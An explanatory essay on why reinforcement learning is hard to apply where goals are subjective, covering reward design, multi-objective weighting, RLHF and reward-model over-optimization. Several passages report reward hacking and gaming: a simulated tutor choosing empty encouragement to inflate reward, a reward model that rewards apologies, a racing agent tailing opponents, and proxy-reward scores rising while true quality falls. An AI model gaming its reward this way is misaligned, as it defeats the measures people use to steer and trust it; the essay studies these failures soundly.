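# Why reinforcement learning is hard to apply where objectives are subjective: education, game design and user wellbeing

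## The claim, and what reinforcement learning needs from a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. Its most famous successes are in board games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. It began with random moves and the rules of the game, and learned by playing against itself. The only reward was the result of each game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.

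The same kind of algorithm could be used to teach a ten-year-old to add fractions, or to design a game level that people enjoy, but somebody would have to supply the numerical reward. The rules of Go determine who won, but no rule determines whether the child has understood or whether the level is fun.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for playing it, and programs had to learn that knowledge from recorded games or from self-play. So Go being the simpler task doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning worked there. Experts could not write down what makes a position good, but they could always tell who had won, and that was enough to train a program.

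### States, actions and returns

A simple tutoring program illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The situation at each step is the *state*, and the program has some information about it, in this case the pupil's answers so far. The program's *policy* is the rule that uses this information to choose an *action*, such as giving a hint or leaving the pupil to struggle. After each action, the program receives a reward, the state changes, and the cycle repeats.

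Suppose a pupil gets three practice questions and, a week later, a test without help. The designer awards 1 point for each right answer in practice and 3 points for passing the test. With a policy that always hints, the pupil gets all three practice questions right but fails the test, while with one that never hints, the pupil gets only one right but passes.

The algorithm compares policies by their *return*, which is the sum of the rewards. The sum is usually *discounted*, meaning that each further step into the future multiplies the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

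G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄

| Policy | Rewards in order | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hint | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2.71 | 1.75 |
| Never hint | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 3.00 | 0.63 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the policy without hints comes out slightly ahead, but at 0.5 it does much worse. In this example, the discount factor determines whether next week's test matters, so choosing it is a teaching decision, not just a technical one.

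A real program has to estimate these returns by trying actions, including ones that currently look worse, which is called *exploration*. AlphaZero could explore in simulated games, whereas a bad experiment by the tutor wastes a pupil's lesson. *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 Heidelberg University blog post by Stefan Riezler, raises the same problem for machine translation, where commercial systems can hardly explore because doing so means showing customers inferior translations. Riezler adds that rewards in games are "unambiguous, accurate, and plentiful", while human feedback can be ambiguous, misdirected and sparse.

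The last term is *hidden state*, a fact that matters for the decision but that the program cannot observe directly. For example, a pupil who copied the hint and a pupil who understands common denominators both type 5/6, so the program records the same answer even though they need different next steps. Go has no hidden state because the whole position is visible on the board.

### Li's argument

*Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Yuxi Li, 2022) surveys applications of reinforcement learning from robotics to healthcare and closes by asking when the method is helpful. It helps to have a perfect model of the problem, a good simulator or a great deal of data, but the objective also matters. In natural science and engineering, Li writes, the objective may be clear, have a standard answer and be straightforward to evaluate. Li gives the example of AlphaGo, which had a perfect simulator and a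 clear goal, to win. Problems in social science and the arts usually involve people, and therefore psychology. There the objective is "usually subjective, may not have a standard answer", and may be hard to evaluate. Li's examples are education and game design.

Li argues that reinforcement learning is hard to use with people, not that it can't work. Li concedes that technical problems can also have several objectives, or a reward that is hard to specify. Li also notes that recommender systems, which choose articles or videos for users, are in successful commercial use because data are plentiful, although the ones that face human users still have problems.

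Li leaves the word "subjective" unanalysed, and it covers several different troubles. Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning needs one number that ranks outcomes as wanted.
2. People disagree about that ranking.
3. The wanted outcome is hidden, or comes late.
4. People respond to the system, and it changes them.

The demand for a single number goes back to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, observes that the truth of this depends on what one means by "goals". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the dependence exactly. They treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, and between gambles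 over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They then prove that a reward attached to single steps can express the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

- Completeness: any two options compare, if only as a tie.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them.
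- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- A condition on time: putting the same first step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor, γ(t).

When all five conditions hold, the value u of a history is the reward for its first step t plus the discounted value of the rest, h: u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). This is the sum from the tutoring example, written one step at a time.

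Several aims can still meet the conditions if a designer can say how much of one is worth how much of another, because the designer can then add them up. Bowling and colleagues discuss the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. David Silver and others similarly argued in 2021 that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) is a reply contesting their preference for the single number. The conditions do fail for some ordinary goals. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one quantity while holding the average of another above a floor can violate both independence and continuity. A school could reasonably have a goal of this form, such as raising test scores as far as possible while keeping average anxiety below a certain level. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds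 that a scalar reward cannot encode goals that contain incomparable or incommensurable values.

The standard method takes one number by definition, so the premise supports Li's argument only if the alternatives have the same problem. Researchers have built methods that track several rewards at once or respect constraints, but somebody still has to choose the weights or set the minimum, which requires the same judgement at a different point in the design. If the premise is read as covering these methods too, it looks sound.

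A separate difficulty is that people write bad rewards even when nobody disputes the goal. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 expert practitioners a toy world, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The experts could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Of the 30, 53% wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that the best policy under it departed significantly from what they intended. A typical cause was that they scored how good each situation looked, while the algorithm adds scores up over time. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is too high, for instance, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. In a separate computational experiment,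 some rewards that worked well at a discount factor of 0.8 worked badly at 0.99. These failures occurred without any subjective goal, so a badly written reward in a tutoring program is not, by itself, evidence that the aims of teaching are contested.

For disagreement about objectives to make reinforcement learning hard to apply, it must persist even when people accept the same evidence, and it must be large enough to change which policy is best. Two teachers may prefer different lessons only because neither knows which one works, and a trial could settle that. But if one wants the fastest progress and the other wants children to still like mathematics at the end of the school year, they could accept the same trial results and still disagree. A designer can ignore even this dispute if every reasonable weighting of the two goals leads to the same lesson.

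A late outcome alone is weak evidence that reinforcement learning will be hard to apply, because the reward in Go is also late. It arrives only at the end of the game, and the program has to work out which moves deserved the credit. AlphaZero could still learn because it could play an almost unlimited number of games, generated by 5,000 specialised processors, and because each result was exact. For education, Li relays a recent workshop's list of challenges, which includes the lack of simulators, students' knowledge that is only partly observable, and outcome measurements that are both delayed and noisy. The difficulty comes from the combination, so the premise requires showing both that the outcome is late or hidden and that nobody can easily repeat the episode or accurately check the result at the end.

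The theorem of Bowling and colleagues does not solve this problem. In the version where a designer sets the goal for a separate learning program, the preferences are over histories of what the designer observes, which may well be more than the program observes. But if nothing that either of them observes reflects understanding, the designer has nothing to base the reward on.

The premise that people respond and change is the easiest to overstate. Actions normally change the state in reinforcement learning, and a tutor that left its pupil unchanged would be useless. The premise supports the claim only if the system changes either what the person would count as a good outcome or how the person's behaviour relates to what the designer meant to measure. A player who comes to enjoy harder levels has changed in the first way. A pupil who discovers that wrong answers bring hints, and starts guessing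 to get them, has changed in the second. In Go, by contrast, the definition of winning stays the same however well anyone plays.

Difficulty measuring an outcome and disagreement about which outcome is desirable can occur separately. A child's ability to add fractions can't be observed directly, but hardly anyone disputes that it is worth having. People who have watched the same session of a horror game can still disagree about how frightening it should be. Better tests would help measure the child's ability, but they wouldn't settle the disagreement about the game.

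### Proxies and Goodhart's law

In practice, designers reward a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome they want, such as right answers for understanding or minutes played for fun. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. For example, a tutoring program rewarded for right answers can raise its score by setting easier questions.

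Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in small artificial worlds such as grids and branching trees. They drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at varying distances from it. Then they optimised each proxy increasingly hard while tracking the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell.

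They explain this geometrically, treating each policy as a point in a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction. Moving the policy in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a wall of the solid and has to turn along it. After a turn, the true reward may fall even though the proxy is still rising.

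The 19.3% figure does not predict what would happen in classrooms, because the rewards were random and no such drop occurred in most of the experiments. The shape of the curve matters more, because a flawed proxy and the real outcome can improve together early on, so a short pilot with gentle optimisation may look like a success on both. Karwowski and colleagues could detect the later fall because they had written the true reward themselves, but a school or game studio has no such reward to check against.

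### Li's proposal, and what has changed since 2022

As a remedy, Li suggests that ideas from psychology might connect reinforcement learning with the fields where people are involved, "e.g., by defining a reward function". Li names three: intrinsic motivation (doing something because the activity itself is satisfying), flow (absorbed concentration, usually linked to a challenge that matches one's skill) and self-determination theory (the view that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to thrive). Li describes these as measurable parameters that designers can aim at, and remarks that the motivation theory appears under-explored in AI. If psychologists have already found what makes learning or play go well, and can measure it, a designer could reward that instead of clicks and quiz scores. The proposal takes up a few sentences and includes no experiment, so it is best read as a hypothesis.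 Any measure built on these theories would also be a proxy, so Goodhart's law would apply to it too.

When Li wrote the survey, few businesses used reinforcement learning. Li attributed this to the lack of a "killer application" comparable to face and speech recognition for deep learning. The survey lists InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback, as one of many recent products. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training language models, and the rewards often come from people's judgements of the answers. Products built on those models have more than a billion users, and one person may use a system to learn fractions while another uses the same system for company late at night.

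## When people disagree about what to reward

Li's word "subjective" has at least three meanings, and each creates a different problem for whoever writes the reward. An objective may concern somebody's experience, such as whether a player is having fun. People may disagree about it, as they do about what school is for. Or it may combine several aims, such as enjoyment and learning, with no agreed way to weigh one against another.

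Experience can be fairly easy to measure. Motion sickness in a virtual reality game exists only in the player's experience, but a studio can ask players how sick they feel. Their answers are probably good enough to compare two versions of the game, and hardly anyone disputes that less sickness is better. A reward based on those answers would be noisy, but the studio would know what it was trying to measure.

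Disputes and competing aims also arise in ordinary engineering. The operator of a dam wants electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding, all of which engineers can measure or estimate without asking how anybody feels. But water held back for summer crops leaves less room for a flood, and farmers may weigh that trade-off differently from the town downstream. These aims have no natural common unit, though the aims in some technical problems do. In a survey of decision-making with several objectives, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) give the example of a trading program whose reward is the money it gains or loses.

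So Li's distinction between technical fields and fields that involve people roughly holds for experience, but not for disagreement or competing aims.

### Human choices behind clear rewards

Mathewson (2024) raises a stronger objection in *The Reward Problem*, that people's judgements went into the reward even in reinforcement learning's famous successes. Go has several rule sets, which in rare cases give different results for the same game. Somebody had to choose among them for AlphaGo, and DeepMind trained it under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game.

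OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, is a clearer case. Its developers rewarded a weighted combination of signals from the game. They set the weights by balancing their opinions of each signal's importance against experimental results. They also trained a version that was only rewarded for winning and penalized for losing. That version learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training.

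Sony's racing program for Gran Turismo had to be competitive while following sportsmanship rules that its developers called important but under-specified. At first they rewarded progress around the track and penalized errors such as hitting a wall. The program then learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a collision, so the developers added a reward for overtaking.

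These examples weaken Li's contrast, though not all equally. Once Go players have accepted a rule set, they accept the result too, so the choice of rules hardly matters. The Dota weights were opinions about how to win, and the developers could test them by seeing whether the program won. A school that weights learning against enjoyment has no final score to test its weights against. Sportsmanship is closest to the school's problem, since two fair-minded racing fans can disagree about whether the same overtaking move was acceptable. Go has a convention that everyone involved has already agreed to, which education mostly lacks, and this difference has little to do with whether the field is technical.

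### Which condition a disputed goal breaks

Two teachers who disagree can each satisfy all five conditions that the reward hypothesis requires. Suppose one would give up two units of enjoyment for one unit of learning, and the other would give up two units of learning for one unit of enjoyment. A designer could write a good reward for either teacher.

If the designer decides that the school prefers one lesson to another only when both teachers do, the school will have no preference between many pairs of lessons, and its goal fails completeness. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this lack of preference from a tie, where someone has judged that they would be equally satisfied with, say, an apple or a banana.

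Philosophers often use a small improvement to tell the two cases apart. If a lesson of drill and a lesson of games were tied, slightly improving the drill worksheet would make drill the better choice. But teachers who are deadlocked over the two lessons will still be deadlocked after that improvement. A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each lesson a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

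A single person can be in the same position. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of a stick and a billiard ball. The stick can't simply be greater than the ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. A teacher may think the same about curiosity and exam results.

The school could decide by majority instead. With three teachers and no ties, a majority always prefers one of any two options, but these preferences can form a cycle. Suppose the first teacher ranks drill over games over a mixed lesson, the second ranks games over mixed over drill, and the third ranks mixed over drill over games. Majorities then prefer drill to games, games to mixed, and mixed to drill, which violates transitivity. A designer can avoid this by choosing a weight personally. The resulting reward will satisfy every condition, but it reflects the designer's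 view rather than the school's.

Some goals are hard to express as a reward even when everyone agrees on them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a reward that depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier, can't express certain tasks. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the program's state is just its position.

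A version of their argument fits a classroom. Suppose a school will accept either of two methods for teaching fractions, A or B, provided the tutor uses the same one in both of two lessons. For the plans AA and BB both to be best, they must earn the same total, M:

r₁(A) + r₂(A) = r₁(B) + r₂(B) = M

Together, the inconsistent plans AB and BA use the same four rewards as the consistent plans, so their totals add up to 2M. Since no plan can total more than M, AB and BA must each total exactly M. A reward that makes the consistent plans optimal therefore makes the inconsistent plans optimal too.

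This also happens outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, and nearly all the settings they tried produced some sets that no reward could express. In the fractions example, the designer can solve the problem by adding the method used in the first lesson to the tutor's state, then penalising a switch to another method.

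Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that take a small environment and a stated task and either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. They separate deciding what the task is from expressing it as a reward, and their algorithms do only the second. The teachers have not yet decided what the task is, and no algorithm of this sort can help them until they do.

### Three lesson plans

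A designer who knows how well each lesson meets every aim can still go wrong by adding up the scores. Suppose a school scores three lesson plans for learning and enjoyment. Let w be the weight on learning, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on enjoyment.

| Plan | Learning | Enjoyment | Weighted score | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Games | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
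| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so either drill or games always scores at least 5. The mixed lesson scores 4 whatever the weights are, so the program never chooses it. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 would switch the program's choice for every pupil from games to drill. Yet many teachers would pick the mixed lesson, because it is the only one that gives a pupil some of both.

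Assigning each pupil to drill or games by coin toss produces an average of (5, 5), which beats the mixed lesson on both counts. A head teacher who saw only the averages would be pleased, even though half the pupils would have learned nothing and the other half would have had a miserable time.

One way to favour balance is to score a lesson by the lower of its two numbers, but the result depends on whether the designer scores or averages first. If the designer scores each pupil's lesson and then averages the scores, the coin toss gets 0 and the mixed lesson gets 4. If the designer averages each number across pupils and then takes the lower average, the coin toss gets 5 and wins again. Researchers call the first method *expected scalarised returns*. Malerba and Mannion (2021), in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, observe that non-linear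 scores of this kind are often the most natural way to express what users want, although most research has used weighted sums.

A single number can rank the mixed lesson first. The pupil-by-pupil score does so, and it satisfies all four of the conditions on preferences between gambles. The example therefore counts only against fixed weights. Averaging first violates one of the conditions, independence. Drill and games both score 0, so a half-and-half mixture of the two should be no better than games alone, but it scores 5.

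The pupil-by-pupil score does conflict with the condition on time when a lesson has several parts. Suppose a pupil gets the drill lesson in the morning and the games lesson in the afternoon. The day's totals are 10 and 10, so the lower total is 10. But if the designer rewards each half of the day by its own lower number, the same day earns 0, because each lesson scores 0 on one of the two measures. Memory helps here too, because the program can keep running totals and receive its reward at the end of the day. Someone still has to defend taking the lower number, rather than a milder preference for balance, to a colleague who thinks learning matters more.

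### Learning and engagement in Crystal Island

The same kind of choice arises in real teaching software. *Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Singla, Rafferty and colleagues, 2021) mentions hints, which can help a student finish the current task quickly or do better on future tasks, though the same hint does not always do both. One study comes close to measuring how much the weights matter in practice.

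*Balancing Learning and Engagement in Game-Based Learning Environments with Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Sawyer, Rowe and Lester, 2017) uses Crystal Island, a game in which middle-school students learn microbiology while investigating an epidemic on a remote island. A planning program adapts the game at 12 kinds of decision point. It decides, for example, whether to give the student a quiz, and how much detail a sick character gives about her symptoms.

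To gather data, the researchers had the program make these decisions at random. They ran the game with 300 students from one school and 153 from another, each of whom played until they solved the mystery or 55 minutes had passed. Discarding incomplete records left 10,057 decisions, about 25 per player. The researchers defined two rewards, both given only at the end. One was the student's improvement on a 19-question test, adjusted for what the student already knew. The other was the student's score on a questionnaire about "presence", the sense of really being in the virtual world, which they used as a proxy for engagement.

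The researchers let whoever installs the game choose the weights. Ordinary planning methods estimate one value for each action in each state. Theirs estimates a set of pairs, expected learning and expected presence, and keeps only the pairs that would be best under some weighting. This produces a set of policies suited to different weights. Sawyer, Rowe and Lester suggest that a teacher preparing a class for end-of-year tests might put learning first, while an after-school programme might put engagement first.

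The menus had between 3 and 11 policies for each kind of decision, with a median of 7, so the weights changed what the program would do. As the weight on learning fell, the program gave fewer quizzes to students who had read many of the books in the game and already knew a lot of microbiology. The researchers think quizzes may help learning but interrupt the game.

Some disagreements, however, made little or no difference. For the number of scans a student could initially run in the virtual laboratory, a single policy was best at every learning weight from 0.58 to 1, so two teachers with weights of 0.6 and 0.95 would choose the same policy despite disagreeing quite strongly. For the sick character's symptoms, lowering the learning weight from 1 to 0.75 changed the policy but reduced expected learning only from 0.122 to 0.121. A menu like this helps people identify which disagreements about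 weights are worth discussing.

The main comparison is less informative. Averaged over the 12 kinds of decision, policies that weighted the two rewards equally did better than a single-reward policy on the reward it left out, and worse on the reward it optimized. But the researchers used the same model, estimated from the students' data, to find the policies and to score them. Within such a model, giving presence more weight can't reduce expected presence, so the direction of the result was more or less guaranteed. They did not test the policies on new students.

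The method also relies on weighted sums, so it would never select the mixed lesson from the example above. The meaning of "equal weights" depends on the units. The researchers divided each presence score by the highest one in their data, and on a different scale a weight of 0.5 would have represented a different trade-off.

### Limits, personal rewards and votes

If weights are the problem, a designer can replace some of them with limits, such as a minimum for enjoyment. *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) compared weights with limits in a simulated tutor that taught Python to simulated students, over 120 sessions of 150 interactions each. One of the tutor's eight actions was to offer encouragement, which raised engagement more than any other action but taught the students nothing.

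A tutor with engagement as its only reward chose encouragement 25.8% of the time. Another tutor had a weighted reward, with 0.5 on mastery of the material, 0.3 on engagement and 0.2 on whether the action suited the student. It chose encouragement more often, 32.6% of the time.

Differences in scale may be part of the explanation. The researchers multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100 before applying weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Encouragement could raise engagement by 0.8, which adds 0.8 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.72 to the reward. A typical step in mastery was about 0.01, which adds 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5. One round of encouragement could therefore earn more reward than a typical step in mastery, even though mastery had the larger weight.

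When the researchers kept the weights but enforced prerequisites and a minimum average level of mental effort, encouragement fell to 12.2%. Their index of reward hacking, which is high when a tutor earns a lot of reward while breaking the researchers' safety rules, fell from 0.317 to 0.102. This is weaker support for limits than it looks, partly because one of the three rules in the index is the minimum effort that the new tutor had to meet, which guaranteed some of the improvement. Differences in learning between the weighted tutor and the limited one were not statistically significant. A tutor rewarded only for mastery scored about as well, at 0.105, and hardly ever used encouragement. The researchers also acknowledge that assuming encouragement teaches nothing is a worst case, since it may keep a struggling student going.

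The deeper objection is that setting a limit also sets an exchange rate. With the three lesson plans, a rule that every pupil must get at least 4 for enjoyment selects the mixed lesson. If the minimum rises to 5, only games qualifies, and learning drops from 4 to 0. Choosing 4 over 5 therefore means deciding how much learning a point of enjoyment is worth. It also matters whether the limit applies to each pupil or to the average. If average enjoyment must be at least 4, learning is highest when 60% of pupils get drill and 40% get games. The averages are then 6 for learning and 4 for enjoyment, but every pupil gets a lopsided lesson again.

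A designer could write a separate reward for each person instead of seeking a common one. This works well when people's outcomes don't affect each other. For example, players of a single-player horror game can each set how frightening it should be, so they don't need to agree. Sawyer, Rowe and Lester's menu would suit this approach because changing the weights requires no retraining.

Schooling is a harder case because several people have a stake in what a child learns. The child may want games, the parents may want exam results and the state may want literate voters. A separate reward for each child resolves this disagreement only if the child's wishes are the only ones that count, and most adults would not let a ten-year-old drop fractions. Adults too may choose things that aren't good for them, so even a personal reward may not reflect a person's wellbeing. Personal rewards are also not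 enough when people share an outcome, such as a lesson that a class works on together or the rules of an online match.

When people must share a result, they can at least agree on who decides. Go players do something similar when they enter a tournament and accept its rule set, and a school board could vote on the aims of a tutoring program. A fair procedure gives the losers a reason to accept a reward they would not have chosen, which no choice of weights can do by itself. This seems to be the best available answer, because limits and personal rewards both leave open who sets them.

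Majority preferences can be circular, as they were with the three teachers, and then the order of the votes may decide the winner. The vote may also leave out people who should have a say. Mathewson raises the concern that the people who design a reward may be an entirely different group from those who live with the resulting behaviour. For example, a company that sells one tutor to thousands of schools doesn't answer to any single school board.

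Voters also need to understand what they are voting for. A board that approved weights of 0.5 for mastery and 0.3 for engagement would probably not have expected the tutor to give more empty encouragement than one built for engagement alone. The board could instead vote on the tutor's behaviour, such as how often well-read pupils should get a quiz. But a tutor may make thousands of decisions in a week, and a board has time to look at only a few.

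## Learning the reward from people's judgements

Even if a school board reviews only a few hundred of a tutor's decisions, a program can use those reviews to predict what the board would think of the rest. This is the main practical way to handle an objective that nobody can write down. People compare examples of a system's output, and an algorithm uses their comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which predicts how they would rate outputs they haven't seen. Researchers call training a system with such a model *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

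For a language model, the usual steps are:

1. The language model writes two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. People repeat this for a large number of prompts.
2. An algorithm fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives any reply a number, r.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies earn higher numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

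To get numbers out of choices, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two replies with equal rewards are each predicted to win half the time. A reply whose reward is 1 higher than the other's is predicted to win 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher, 95%. The algorithm adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 5 to all of them would not change the predictions.

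The formula assumes that people agree on how good each reply is and make random mistakes, mostly when two replies are close in quality. Lindner (2023) argues in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that such assumptions are too simple. Real feedback depends on who gives it and the setting, and it changes as people get used to the system.

### When a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

Suppose a homework tutor can reply with a direct answer or a hint, and asks students which they prefer. For 55% of them, the answer is worth 1 and the hint 0. For the other 45%, the answer is worth 0 and the hint 10. All the students respond honestly and without mistakes.

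With only two replies, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the answer a higher reward than the hint, by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Yet the average value to students is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 for the hint and 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for the answer. A tutor trained on this reward would learn to give answers, which on average are worth about an eighth as much as hints.

The data don't record the 1 and the 10, because a student with a mild preference and a student with a strong one click the same button. The small gap of 0.20 doesn't reveal the problem either, because identical students who can barely tell the two replies apart would produce the same gap.

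Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, a college admissions chatbot has customers mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

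They also proved that, given such disagreements, the fitted reward ranks the options by their *Borda count* if people compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the options. With three options, a voter's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0, and the option with the most points wins. An option's score therefore depends on how often people prefer it to the others, not on how strongly they prefer it.

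With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, but a third option can change the result. Suppose the tutor can also reply with encouragement. The 55% rank the answer first, then the hint, then encouragement. The 45% rank the hint first, then encouragement, then the answer.

| Average points per student | Answer | Hint | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
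| The 55% claim to like encouragement more than hints | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The hint now wins, although no student has changed their preference between hints and answers. So whoever picks the replies that people compare has some control over what the system learns. The 55% can make the answer win again by pretending to prefer encouragement to hints. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which voting theorists have long known about.

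The Borda count also hides the circular majorities of the three teachers who ranked drill, games and a mixed lesson. Each plan would get an average of 1 point per teacher, so the reward model would score all three equally. A designer might conclude from those scores that the teachers were indifferent, even though each had a firm favourite.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward does rank options by their average value if the differences between people behave like random noise with the same spread for every option. But they prove that no method can recover the average value in every case from comparisons alone, however many it has. They also warn that a system that gave full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

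One possible fix is to ask for ratings instead of comparisons. In a 2018 machine translation experiment described in Riezler's Heidelberg University post, people agreed with each other more when rating translations on a five-point scale than when comparing pairs. A reward model fitted to ratings of just 800 translations improved a translation system. Part of the agreement came from standardizing each rater's scores to correct for some people being harsher than others.

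Standardizing makes sense when everyone is judging the quality of a translation. In the tutoring example, however, it would make the gap between one student's 1 and 0 equal to the gap between another student's 10 and 0, and the intensity would be lost again. Without standardizing, somebody has to decide that one student's 10 means the same as another's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest making the disagreement visible with a reward model that predicts a spread of values for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies, half judged by people for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labelling which were which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher than a safe one 25.1% of the time. When one version of the new model scored each reply by the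 low end of its spread, this fell to 13.4%, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

Pessimism is reasonable when one of the two concerns is safety. It's less clear how a tutor should respond to a wide spread. If the tutor can find out which students want hints, it can treat them differently, which raises the average value to 5.05. But a wide spread by itself shows only that people disagree.

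### Over-optimization

A reward model is a proxy, so training hard against it can backfire even when all the raters agree. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward apologies, so a language model trained against it could raise its score by apologizing.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported early measurements of this problem. Tracking people's real preferences throughout training takes a huge number of human labels, so the study used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. This model supplied the labels for training a proxy reward model, and the researchers compared the two models' scores as training went on. The gold-standard model's score rose and then fell.

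A simple formula fits the gold score under reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical distance). The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model and how much data it had. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero at log d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. The penalty for drifting, in the third step of RLHF, can be seen as an attempt to stop near the peak. But locating the peak requires gold scores, and a developer who could easily get plenty of them could have trained on them instead.

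Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's comparisons, but they still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The methods can also come to rely on the length of replies, and correcting for length did not fix the over-optimization.

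### Rubrics and model judges

In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid human judgements because a program can check the final answer or run the code against tests, and the result is the reward. For questions without a checkable answer, such as requests for medical advice, a common approach in 2025 and 2026 has been to write a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and have another language model judge whether a reply meets each one.

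In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, usually working from a reference answer. In the version with explicit weights, an "essential" criterion counted 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall counted 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight. For example, if a parent asks about a baby's fever, a good reply should say when to seek urgent care (essential), ask how old the baby is (important) and explain how to take a temperature (optional). A reply that does everything except ask the baby's age gets 1.3/2.0, or 0.65.

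Another version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the fixed weights. With a single rating, though, nobody has written down how much each criterion counts, so a doctor who disagrees with the trade-off has nothing specific to object to.

In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The rows below differ only in the information given to a model judge, which rated replies from 1 to 10.

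| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

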